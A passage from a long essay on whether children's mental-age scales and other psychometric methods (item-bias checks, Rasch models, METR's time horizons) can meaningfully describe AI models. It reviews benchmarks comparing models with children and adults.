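| 7 | 39 | 90 | 91 | 90 |
| 8 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 100 |

Psychologists now call this *differential item functioning*, which means that people from different groups have unequal chances of passing an item even when their overall ability is the same. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure, a common check for it, compares the two groups' odds of passing within each band of ability and then pools the bands:

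α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

Here A residents pass and B fail, C schoolchildren pass and D fail, and N is the number of people in the band. If the item works the same way in both groups, α is close to 1. Doll's percentages, with some group sizes inferred from them, give an α of about 7.7 for the days of the week and 0.29 for the pennies. At the same mental age, the residents' odds of reciting the days were nearly eight times the schoolchildren's, and their odds of counting the pennies were less than a third of the schoolchildren's. The American test publisher ETS counts a difference as large if the ratio is above about 1.9 or below about 0.53 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

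Doll could not explain the pattern. The residents were older and had had more time to learn the days of the week, but they had also had much more practice in counting. Repeating five digits was slightly harder for them than for the schoolchildren, but repeating seven was easier.

Doll also showed how much the pattern could affect a mental age. He built two short scales with two tests for each year, one from tests that were relatively hard for the residents and the other from tests that were mostly easy for them. Schoolchildren who averaged 6.4 on the full scale averaged 6.2 on the first short scale and 6.0 on the second. Residents who averaged 6.3 on the full scale averaged 5.6 on the first and 6.7 on the second. Doll used these same people's results to choose the tests, which probably exaggerates the gap. But when a group has its own order of difficulty, its mental age will depend on which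 tests the builder includes.

### Looking for misplaced items in a model's results

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure compares groups, so testing AI with it requires many models; repeated runs of one model still count as one subject. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) describes using it to compare groups of models on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The researchers sorted the models into three bands of ability and simulated 5,000 sets of results in which no item favoured either group. They set the cut-off for flagging an item high enough that no item reached it in 95 per cent of the simulations. Without this precaution, a tester who checks a hundred items at the usual 5 per cent level will flag about five by chance.

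To check a single AI model, a tester can take the item difficulties from the children's answers, estimate the model's ability from its total score, and compare its predicted and actual pass rates on each item. Suppose the Rasch model predicts a 90 per cent pass rate on an item and the AI model passes it in 60 of 100 runs. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, so the actual rate is ten standard errors below the prediction, a gap that chance cannot explain.

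These methods work best when only a few items are out of place, because the tester uses the rest to judge ability. According to *Item Response Theory* (2021), the Mantel–Haenszel procedure assumes that every item except the one being tested works the same way in both groups. But a model may differ from children on most items, in which case equal total scores do not mean equal ability, and the tester may flag the wrong items.

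If a tester finds many misplaced items, deleting them until the rest fit would be a mistake, because it would remove the items on which the model falls behind children, which are evidence of what it cannot do. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) cautions that an item with differential functioning is not necessarily unfair. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) examined 42,180 items from American school tests and found that many of the words linked to differential functioning came from minor topics the tests were meant to cover.

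### Models on tasks for children

LEVANTE-bench, released in June 2026, allows a more direct comparison than exam questions do, because its norms come from children of the ages that a mental age refers to. Tan and colleagues tested 22 models on six of the LEVANTE tasks and compared them with 1,547 children aged five to twelve. They gave each model every item at least ten times and shuffled the answers between runs. The models did fairly well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, but poorly on matrix reasoning, which involves completing a grid of patterns. On mental rotation, which involves telling a turned copy of a shape from its mirror image, all the models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

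Across the six tasks, the more capable models had an order of difficulty closer to the children's. But even the best models' orders matched the children's significantly less closely than the orders from two random halves of the children matched each other. The match between halves is a sensible standard, since we cannot expect a model to match children better than other children do.

Within each task, the correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small. Children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate, while models did better with solid ones. In mathematics, models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture, whereas children had the most trouble with multiplication and fractions. A model with this profile could fail items at an early level and pass items at a later one,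 as the invented model does.

Some of the small correlations have a simpler cause. If a model guesses on every item, as the models may have done in mental rotation, its correct answers are random and will not follow any order of difficulty. Tan and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics because both models answered every item in the analysis correctly, which left no failures to put in order.

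Chen, Xie and colleagues reported an even wider gap on visual tasks in *Baby Vision* (January 2026). Their benchmark, BabyVision, has 388 picture questions of 22 kinds that require little language, such as following a path through a maze or matching an object to its shadow. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 per cent. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 per cent. Twenty children at each of the ages three, six, ten and twelve took a twenty-question version. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points worse than the six-year-olds, and most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds.

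Gemini's successes and failures don't follow the human order of difficulty, so we can't conclude that it had the eyesight of a four- or five-year-old. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfold a cube | 78 | 42 | 38 |
| Count the blocks in a stack | 100 | 21 | 16 |
| Find the way through a maze | 95 | 30 | 15 |
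| Complete a logical pattern | 100 | 68 | 68 |

Adults found unfolding a cube the hardest kind of task and made no mistakes counting blocks, but both models did about twice as well on the cubes as on the blocks. Ranking all 22 kinds of task by the published scores gives a correlation of 0.30 between the adults and Gemini and 0.33 between the adults and GPT-5.2, but 0.60 between the two models. These correlations are rough because the adults had perfect scores on nine of the kinds, which therefore tie. Children's scores would give a better ranking, but twenty questions are too few to measure 22 kinds, and all the children came from a single school population.

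ChildBench is larger, with 5,346 questions in ten tasks that include counting, spatial reasoning and visual tracking. The AAAI paper *Easy for Children, Hard for AI* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presented the benchmark and reported that five-year-olds answered 96 per cent of the questions correctly. The best of the small models, which had 7 billion parameters and extra training, scored 52 per cent. Much larger models might have done better with the same training. ChildBench can show that a model lacks some early skills, but because five-year-olds answer nearly every question correctly, it cannot show whether the model would acquire later skills in the human order.

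The BabyVision and ChildBench scores come from models that their developers have since replaced. The scores are good evidence that models could lack skills young children have, but they do not show which skills the latest models lack.

### A general factor does not settle the order

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on twelve tests and found a strong general factor, meaning that a single dimension accounted for much of the variation in scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three broad factors rather than one in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Someone might still argue that a model's abilities are correlated strongly enough for one number, such as a mental age, to summarise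 them.

The trouble is that these correlations contain no information about which tasks are harder. We can write the score of model *m* on task *j* as

score = μ_j + λ_j g_m + noise

where g_m is the model's general ability, λ_j is how strongly the task depends on it, and μ_j is the average score on the task. A task with a low μ_j is a hard one. But a correlation does not change when we add the same amount to every model's score on a task, so μ_j has no effect on it.

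Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 per cent on fractions, and 10, 20 and 30 per cent on counting objects. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the variation among the models. Yet counting is much harder than fractions for all three models, while for children fractions are harder.

Doll's residents are a real example. Their results on his two short scales correlated at 0.90 and 0.92 with their results on the full scale, so all three scales ranked the residents in much the same order. But the two short scales could still give them mental ages a year apart.

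A general factor is a good reason to place models on a common scale, and the models that Kordi and colleagues tested seem to share an order of difficulty suited to such a scale. But the scale would reflect what is difficult for models, which is no reason to attach children's ages to its levels.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the speed of change

The unevenness may be temporary. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that players have to work out without instructions. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79 per cent for Anthropic's Claude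 Fable 5.2 on the same setup.

Individual gaps can close within months, so a tester should not assume that a weakness found in January still exists in December. There is also some evidence that the order of difficulty becomes more like the human one as models improve, since the more capable models in LEVANTE-bench matched children's results more closely. Säuberli and colleagues found no clear effect of model size, but their models were older and mostly much smaller.

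However, a model can close a gap without having followed the human order. Chen and colleagues noted that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 per cent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, before any leading model could score more than 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Models therefore learned to answer questions that require years of study before they learned to solve puzzles that ordinary people can solve without any. Binet's scale could not have placed a child who developed in that order until late in the child's development.

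A children's scale is useful for testing models only while they still fail some of its items, and during that time the order of their failures matters. If models eventually pass every item, neither the scale nor the order will matter.

Testers should therefore repeat the order check on each new model and publish the date and setup with each result. The setup can affect a score as much as several months of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 70.3 to 100 per cent when the testers used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If a model fails the check, a skill profile will describe it better than a mental age.

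## What an age score allows one to predict

A teacher who hears that a new pupil has a mental age of seven can guess how he will do on many tasks that nobody tested. She will expect him to add small numbers, follow the rules of a simple board game and find long division too hard. Someone who hears that an AI system performs like a seven-year-old may make similar guesses about the system. These guesses are the main reason to want an age score, since the list of passed items already shows how the subject did on the test.

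### Why the guesses work for children

Children's abilities improve together partly because their brains and bodies mature on much the same timetable. Memory span, attention and control of the hands all develop over the same years. Schools strengthen the link by teaching the same subjects in roughly the same order. Some skills also depend on others. For example, a boy who can give change from twenty sous must be able to subtract.

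Age can even link skills that have nothing else in common. Among schoolchildren, those with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Suppose that two skills correlate with age at r₁ and r₂, and with each other at r₀ among children of the same age. Across all ages, the correlation between the skills is then

r = r₁r₂ + r₀√((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

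If two skills each correlate with age at 0.8 but are unrelated among children of the same age, their correlation across all ages (r) is 0.64. If their correlation among children of the same age (r₀) is 0.5 instead, r rises to 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82. Most of that correlation, 0.64 of the 0.82, comes from children growing up, which AI models do not do.

A model's skills improve together during training, but not necessarily in the order in which children acquire them. Unlike a child at school, a model can learn from a counting rhyme and a university textbook at the same time. Outsiders have had little chance to check how skills develop in models that take both pictures and text. Tan and colleagues knew of no prominent family of such models whose developers had released the intermediate versions needed to follow a model through training.

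We can still make some predictions when one skill requires another. A model that solves a written problem about change has somehow worked out the difference, so we can reasonably expect it to subtract the same numbers when asked directly. But many skills that look like prerequisites are only ones that children learn first. Children count objects years before they study fractions, yet the models in LEVANTE-bench did worse at counting than at fractions.

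### Adults with a child's mental age

Psychologists have tested this kind of inference on people whose mental age and real age are far apart. An adult with an intellectual disability may have the same mental age as a seven-year-old but has a grown body and decades more experience. If mental age predicts untested abilities well, the two should reason alike.

In the late 1960s the American psychologist Edward Zigler argued that people with an intellectual disability pass through the same stages as other people, in the same order, but more slowly, and stop at a lower level. He limited this claim, known as the *developmental* position, to people whose disability had no known organic cause, such as brain damage or a genetic disorder. Supporters of the *difference* position, such as Norman Ellis, replied that people with an intellectual disability also have particular weaknesses, for example in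 memory, even compared with younger children of the same mental age.

The developmental position makes two predictions. The *similar-sequence* hypothesis is that both groups acquire abilities in the same order. The *similar-structure* hypothesis is that people with the same mental age reason in the same way. The second matters more for predicting untested abilities, because two people can follow the same order in every skill and still be at different points in each.

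John Weisz and Zigler reviewed the evidence on the order in which abilities develop in 1979. They found 3 studies that followed the same people over time and 28 that compared people at different levels. The studies used tasks from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, such as asking whether the amount of water changes when someone pours it into a narrower glass. Nearly all the results fitted a common order, with the possible exception of those from people whose brain-wave recordings were markedly abnormal.

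The evidence on structure is more mixed. In 1981 Weisz and Keith Yeates reviewed 30 studies, with 104 comparisons between groups of equal mental age, again on Piaget's tasks. The groups mostly performed alike when researchers had excluded people whose disability had an organic cause, and the results were less consistent when they had not. In 1986 Bahr Weiss, Weisz and Rebecca Bromfield reviewed 24 studies of more basic processes, such as memory and learning. In those studies, people with a disability did worse overall than younger children of the same mental age. Zigler's supporters could attribute this to motivation, since people who have often failed may expect to fail again, but the difference position predicts this result.

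Counting comparisons that found no difference can also make the groups look more alike than they are. With twenty people in each group, a study has only about a one in three chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation.

Mental age therefore predicted one family of reasoning tasks fairly well and basic processes less well, and it was least reliable for people whose intellectual disability had an organic cause. All of these people had human brains and had grown up among other people. An AI model shares neither trait with the norm group, so predicting its abilities from an age score requires separate evidence.

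### *Penry v. Lynaugh*

The inference had much higher stakes in *Penry v. Lynaugh*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1989. Johnny Paul Penry, sentenced to death for murder in Texas, argued that he reasoned at roughly the level of a seven-year-old. He asked the Court to hold that executing anyone with a mental age of seven or below was cruel and unusual punishment.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor rejected that rule in a part of the opinion that no other justice joined. She noted that neither the judge nor the jury had made a finding about Penry's mental age. One of his own expert witnesses had estimated two different ages for him, a mental age of six and a half and a "social maturity" of nine or ten.

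O'Connor's more general objection came from a brief supporting Penry, in which a professional association conceded that mental age may underestimate the life experience of adults with a disability and overestimate their ability to use logic and foresight. These errors run in opposite directions, so raising or lowering the mental age could not correct both. Similarly, Doll's residents did better than schoolchildren of the same mental age on some tests and worse on others.

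She also worried that people would apply the number to other questions. If the law treated an adult as a seven-year-old for one purpose, it might also deny that adult the right to marry or sign a contract. No intelligence test measures fitness for marriage, so the adult could lose the right to marry over an ability that nobody had tested.

Justice William Brennan, who would have banned executing people with intellectual disabilities, also found it risky for many purposes to treat them as all alike. He based his argument instead on the clinical definition, which requires both a low test score and significant limitations in everyday functioning. The Court later adopted the ban in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), which protects people with the diagnosis as a group and does not depend on a mental age.

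### ConceptNet at four

Researchers have compared programs with schoolchildren since the 1960s. We can judge any such comparison by asking which tasks the program attempted, whose results were used to assign the age, and what people then inferred about other tasks.

An early example was a program by T. G. Evans that solved visual analogies from an intelligence test. Different versions scored from slightly below the median for American ninth-graders to slightly above the median for twelfth-graders. Comparing the program to students was reasonable for those analogies, but it gave no reason to expect that the program could do a ninth-grader's history homework.

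Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, tested ConceptNet 4, a database of common-sense facts that volunteers had entered over the web, on the verbal part of a Wechsler test for children aged four to seven. ConceptNet could not process the questions as an examiner would ask them, so the researchers wrote just under 500 lines of code to convert them into searches. Using the real test items and the publisher's norms, they found a verbal IQ of 100 when they scored ConceptNet as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old.

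The table shows the five subtest scores at age four, where the average for children is 10 and the standard deviation is 3.

| Subtest | Example of the type of question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | What are a pen and a pencil both? | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word reasoning | What can you see through, and is square, and opens? | 7 |
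| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

The verbal IQ uses only three of these subtests. The standard choice is information, word reasoning and vocabulary, on which ConceptNet scored 10, 7 and 13, an average of 10. Its three best subtests put it at the 79th percentile for four-year-olds, an IQ of about 112, while its three worst put it at the 21st, an IQ of about 88. Choosing different subtests could therefore lower the score as much as treating the system as a year older.

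ConceptNet's mistakes were unlike a child's. The researchers invented a riddle with clues describing a big yellowish-brown cat that lives in Africa and has a mane if it is male. ConceptNet's five best answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. They also invented a question about why we put on sunscreen in summer, and it answered that sunscreen is used for "box". A parent who knew only the IQ of 100 would not expect either answer from a four-year-old.

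Ohlsson and colleagues were right to deny that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, and to recommend children's tests for comparing AI systems and finding their weaknesses.

### False beliefs and six-year-olds

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to study *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. In these tasks, the listener knows something that a character does not. For example, a bag labeled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and the listener must say what someone who has read only the label believes is inside.

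In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that an OpenAI model released the previous November had solved 93 per cent of such tasks, a score comparable to that of nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of his versions the bag was transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. The model still answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. A child who understood why the original answer was right would be unlikely to make that mistake.

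Kosinski made his test much stricter in the version published in 2024, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. Each of the 40 tasks had eight stories. One was the false-belief story, three were close variants in which the character knew the truth, and the other four were reversed versions of these. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task. The model that had matched nine-year-olds on the earlier version passed 20 per cent of the tasks. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

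The stricter test is better evidence of the skill, but it makes the age harder to interpret because the children in the earlier studies did not have to pass sets of eight stories. If GPT-4's answers to the eight stories were independent, it would need to be right about 96 per cent of the time on each story to pass 75 per cent of the sets, so it may have been well ahead of six-year-olds on single stories. The format also differed. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers usually test children's understanding of beliefs with picture books, and language models almost always with text alone.

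The result also does little to predict whether a model has the rest of a six-year-old's social understanding. Children usually learn first that people have different preferences, then that what someone knows depends on what they have seen, and only later how to reason about beliefs and hidden emotions. *CogToM* (2026) tested models on tasks from this whole sequence and found a "developmental inversion" in a considerable share of the models, which had more trouble with some of the earlier abilities than with later ones. Passing a six-year-old's task is therefore not good evidence that a model would pass a three-year-old's.

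### A ladder from preschool to high school

In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used school ages to describe the pace of AI progress. He likened GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary school pupil, and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. He argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could, by 2027, produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher.

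Aschenbrenner gave examples of what each model could do and reported exam results, but no children's norms for the ladder as a whole. Although he acknowledged that the comparison was flawed, it was a vivid and memorable summary of how impressive the models seemed at the time.

The ladder cannot support a forecast because years of mental age are not equal steps, so "another jump of the same size" has no definite meaning in school years. Aschenbrenner's forecast rested mainly on growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, which he could count. Whether the forecast proves right depends on those trends and what they produce, and removing the comparison to a preschooler would not weaken the argument.

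### Four models on a developmental battery

Demetriou and colleagues (2025) had much better norms in *Species of Mind*. They gave ChatGPT 5.0, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek several tests they had already used to study cognitive development in Greek-speaking children and young adults.

ChatGPT's score on one test depended on the file format. The test required the models to fill a gap in a four-by-four grid so that every row and column contained one square, one triangle, one circle and one cross. When the researchers supplied the problems as a PDF, ChatGPT solved 25 per cent of the easiest kind, compared with 46 per cent for five-year-olds. Gemini and DeepSeek called the problems unsolvable or gave irrelevant answers. When the researchers supplied the same problems as screenshots, ChatGPT solved all of them, whereas eight-year-olds had solved 87 per cent of the easiest kind.

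The main battery had 85 questions of fourteen kinds, including algebra, analogies, experimental design and mental rotation. The researchers compared the models with people aged about 15, 18 and 22. ChatGPT scored 90 per cent and Gemini 88 per cent, both higher than any human group. DeepSeek is the most useful case for testing the inference, because its total of 66 per cent fell between those of the 18-year-olds and the university students. The table compares their scores on some of the fourteen kinds of question.

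| Kind of question | DeepSeek | 18-year-olds | University students |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fourteen | 66 | 57 | 70 |
| Pattern matrices | 33 | 72 | 90 |
| Visual and spatial | 25 | 62 | 74 |
| Causal relations | 33 | 42 | 58 |
| Algebra | 100 | 82 | 93 |
| Testing a hypothesis | 100 | 56 | 71 |
| What evidence can prove | 100 | 55 | 64 |

If we treated DeepSeek as a typical university student, our prediction of its score on each kind of question would be wrong by 21 percentage points on average. The total score is a far better guide for the human groups. The students scored 13 points higher overall than the 18-year-olds, and if we add 13 points to the 18-year-olds' score on each kind of question, we predict the students' scores with an average error of about 4 points.

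This comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek, because a group average hides how uneven each member's scores are. There were also only about six questions of each kind, so a single answer could change a score by 17 points. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why the model got every hypothesis question right but only a third of the matrices.

Demetriou and colleagues described the models' intelligence as "savant-like", which fits these results better than any age does. They also called DeepSeek's profile "adolescent-like", but that does not fit, because DeepSeek scored far below the 15-year-olds on matrices and spatial questions and far above the students on hypotheses. They also found that the models, like people, did worse on questions designed for higher levels of development, which favours the age comparison.

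The researchers found a strong general factor in the models' results and wrote that this would imply human-level general intelligence. This inference is the study's boldest and its least supported. Four models are too few for a factor analysis, so the researchers generated 300 artificial cases from them. They built a common factor into that simulation, so finding one afterwards is not evidence about the models.

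### What a failure at a child's level shows

Recent age claims have more often been about what models cannot do. For example, Chen and colleagues found that the best model on BabyVision scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. On the short version given to the children, 20 points is a difference of four questions, and the children had one 45-minute class period to finish it.

These norms are weak, but the main inference depends little on them. If a model cannot follow a line through a tangle, it lacks that skill in that format, whatever the exact age at which children acquire it. A developer could reasonably decide not to let the model read wiring diagrams. It would be a mistake to infer that the model also lacks other abilities a three-year-old lacks, such as reading or programming.

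An age claim about a failure needs less support than one about a success. A warning that a model may fail at something easy for small children is useful because people would otherwise assume the model could do it. A report that a model has reached the level of a ten-year-old, however, encourages people to assume that it has all of a ten-year-old's abilities.

### Age comparisons within one skill

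An age comparison immediately gives a general reader a rough idea of a system's ability, which a score of 0.7 on a Rasch scale does not. Designers can also use an age as a target. Shen and colleagues had in mind tutors for children, because a child gets little from a correct explanation they cannot follow. Their agents' language was easier to adjust than their memory, so asking a system to explain something as it would to a seven-year-old is more realistic than asking it to think like one.

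Within one skill, the comparison can even extend to mistakes. Tan and colleagues recorded which wrong answers children chose on each question and compared them with the wrong answers that models gave over at least ten runs. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ d ln(d / m)

where d is the share of children who chose an option, m is the share of the model's runs that ended in that option, and the sum covers all the options. D is zero if the shares are identical. Suppose that 60 per cent of children choose the right answer, 30 per cent a tempting wrong one, and 5 per cent each of the other two. A model that is also right 60 per cent of the time, but gives one of the unpopular answers 30 per cent of the time and the tempting one 5 per cent, has a D of 0.45. Its accuracy is the same as the children's, but its misunderstandings are not.

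In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models answered most like less able children, who were often younger, and the larger models answered most like abler children. Accuracy alone explains part of this, since a model that is nearly always right will resemble children who are nearly always right. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model than on the children's ability. An age comparison that holds for one skill may therefore not hold for another, even within the same test battery.

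A careful claim would name the skill tested and the group of children used for comparison. A developer might report, for example, that a model solved as many written addition problems as the average nine-year-old in a sample of Canadian children. A reader could then expect the model to do about as well on new problems of the same kind, but should ask for a separate test before relying on it to count the apples in a photograph.

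## Grading tasks without using ages

A scale can order tasks by difficulty without tying them to ages. This avoids some problems of mental ages, such as the lack of levels beyond the age at which average performance stops rising. But the scale's builder needs another way to order the tasks, and still has to decide how to score a subject who fails easy tasks and passes hard ones.

### Thorndike's seventeen levels

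The American psychologist Edward L. Thorndike and his staff at Teachers College, Columbia University, worked on such a scale from 1922 to 1925. In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues granted that mental ages were convenient and easy to understand up to about twelve or thirteen. Above that, they considered a mental age as arbitrary as a raw score.

They also doubted that improvement with age was a good basis for choosing tasks. Handwriting and tapping speed would probably separate one year of age from the next better than vocabulary does, but they are much weaker indicators of intelligence. Binet's scale avoided this problem because he tried only tasks he already considered intellectual.

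Their own scale, CAVD, has seventeen levels, from A to Q, and is named after its four kinds of task: completion of sentences, arithmetic, vocabulary and directions. A level normally has ten tasks of each kind, and a subject passes it by getting at least 20 of the 40 right. At level B the examiner asks whether a baby or a man is bigger. At level C the subject completes "We wash clothes with … and water", and at level D he counts fifteen pennies.

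Thorndike and colleagues calculated a task's difficulty from the share of a group that succeeded at it, assuming that ability in the group follows a normal curve. For example, 3,190 ninth-grade pupils tried four sentence completions, and 60, 46.1, 37.1 and 30.5 per cent succeeded. These percentages put the tasks at −0.25, 0.10, 0.33 and 0.51 standard deviations from the group's average. The conversion matters most at the extremes. A drop in the pass rate from 50 to 40 per cent means difficulty rises by a quarter of a standard deviation, but a drop from 11 to 1 per cent means it rises by more than one.

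Ninth-graders would pass nearly every task at the bottom of the scale, so no single group could calibrate all of it. The researchers tested groups ranging from adults with mental ages of three to five up to college graduates, and linked the results through levels that neighbouring groups had both taken. If ability is normally distributed in each group, the unit is the same size at every level, whereas nobody could claim that Binet's years were equal units.

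The tasks were still ordered by their difficulty for people, and Thorndike and colleagues defined difficulty only in relation to a specified group. They thought that whether the order would hold for other people, or for dogs or chickens, was "better ascertained by experiment than prejudged". Whether it holds for AI models should also be tested by experiment.

Each level had forty tasks because a single task measures intelligence badly. Forty per cent of a group may be able to jump a certain hurdle, and forty per cent may know the opposite of a certain word, but the two tasks do not demand equal intelligence. However, a combined score can hide uneven ability. A model that got every vocabulary and completion task right at some level, and every arithmetic and directions task wrong, would score 20 and pass, as would a model that got five tasks of each kind right.

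### Skilled people's time as the measure of difficulty

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. Here are five of them.

| Human time | Task |
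|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Say which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program to convert data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold gain |

The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. METR had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so researchers estimated how long those would take.

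Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with software that let it use tools. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of h as ability and the logarithm of t as difficulty. But METR takes the difficulties from the human times instead of estimating them from the test-takers' answers, as the Rasch model does.

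Suppose a model succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of its attempts at 4-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16. Four hours is 15 minutes doubled four times, so the odds halve with each doubling, and β is 1.

| Human time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
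| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The model's 50% time horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The hour is how long a person takes, and the model may need only a few minutes. Real results never lie exactly on the curve, so a computer finds the h and β that fit best.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while its o3, from 2025, reached 110 minutes. Over those six years the longest horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate but were four to six times shorter.

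*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for the decline. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of the time a human would need for the task, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was about a fifth, so the explanation is probably too simple. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which makes the curve flatter.

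### What the horizon shares with mental age

Both measures express difficulty as a single human quantity. Binet used the age at which children can do a task, and METR uses the time that professionals need for it. Anyone can understand either unit without statistics, and this has made the horizon famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople endlessly reposting the chart, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That suggestion repeats the familiar mistake about mental age, since a model with a horizon of one hour cannot do everything that a professional can do in an hour.

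Time is also an imperfect sign of difficulty. Thorndike and colleagues complained that people sometimes call a task hard when it is only long. Adding ten thousand numbers would take a person all day by hand but is trivial for a computer. The half-life paper makes the same point about AI, and adds that models have trouble with some simple spatial problems that people solve quickly.

Human time nevertheless predicted the models' results well on METR's tasks. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in average success rates, a correlation of about −0.9. The correlations between human and AI difficulty on exam questions were much weaker. METR's stronger correlation is partly due to its range of task lengths. The longest task takes a person about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would rank a three-second question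 below an eight-hour project.

The choice of norm group matters as much as it did in Paris. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real programming jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A job that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The models' results fitted the contractors' times, which makes sense because a model has not worked on the code before either. But a manager who reads "two hours" will probably think of an experienced employee.

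Human time has one clear advantage over age. An age scale stops in the teens, when average performance stops rising, but there is always a longer task. The limit on human time is practical, because someone has to complete a task before it can be timed, and a problem that nobody has solved has no human time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, whereas Binet and Simon needed about half an hour per child.

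### One horizon for uneven skills

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls the original work's focus on software and research an important limitation, and applies the method to other fields, including self-driving and visual computer use (operating a computer through its screen). In METR's (2026) summary of the results, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. METR also estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

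An invented model shows the effect of combining such skills in one test. Its horizon is 16 hours for coding and 15 minutes for visual tasks, a ratio of 64, and β is 1 for both. If half of the tasks at every length are coding and half are visual, the model succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks. It completes 89 per cent of the coding tasks at that length and 11 per cent of the visual ones, so "two hours" describes neither skill well. If three-quarters of the tasks are coding, the length at which the model succeeds half the time rises to more than eight hours, although the model is the same.

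The remedy is to report a separate horizon for each kind of task. METR's main series comes close to this, since nearly all its tasks are technical work that a computer can mark. Its horizons therefore apply only to that kind of work.

### Longer tasks for stronger models

Models soon outgrew the first set of tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks that determined the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. METR had added longer tasks in January. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) combined the new results with the old figures for models released before 2023 and found that the doubling time was still seven months.

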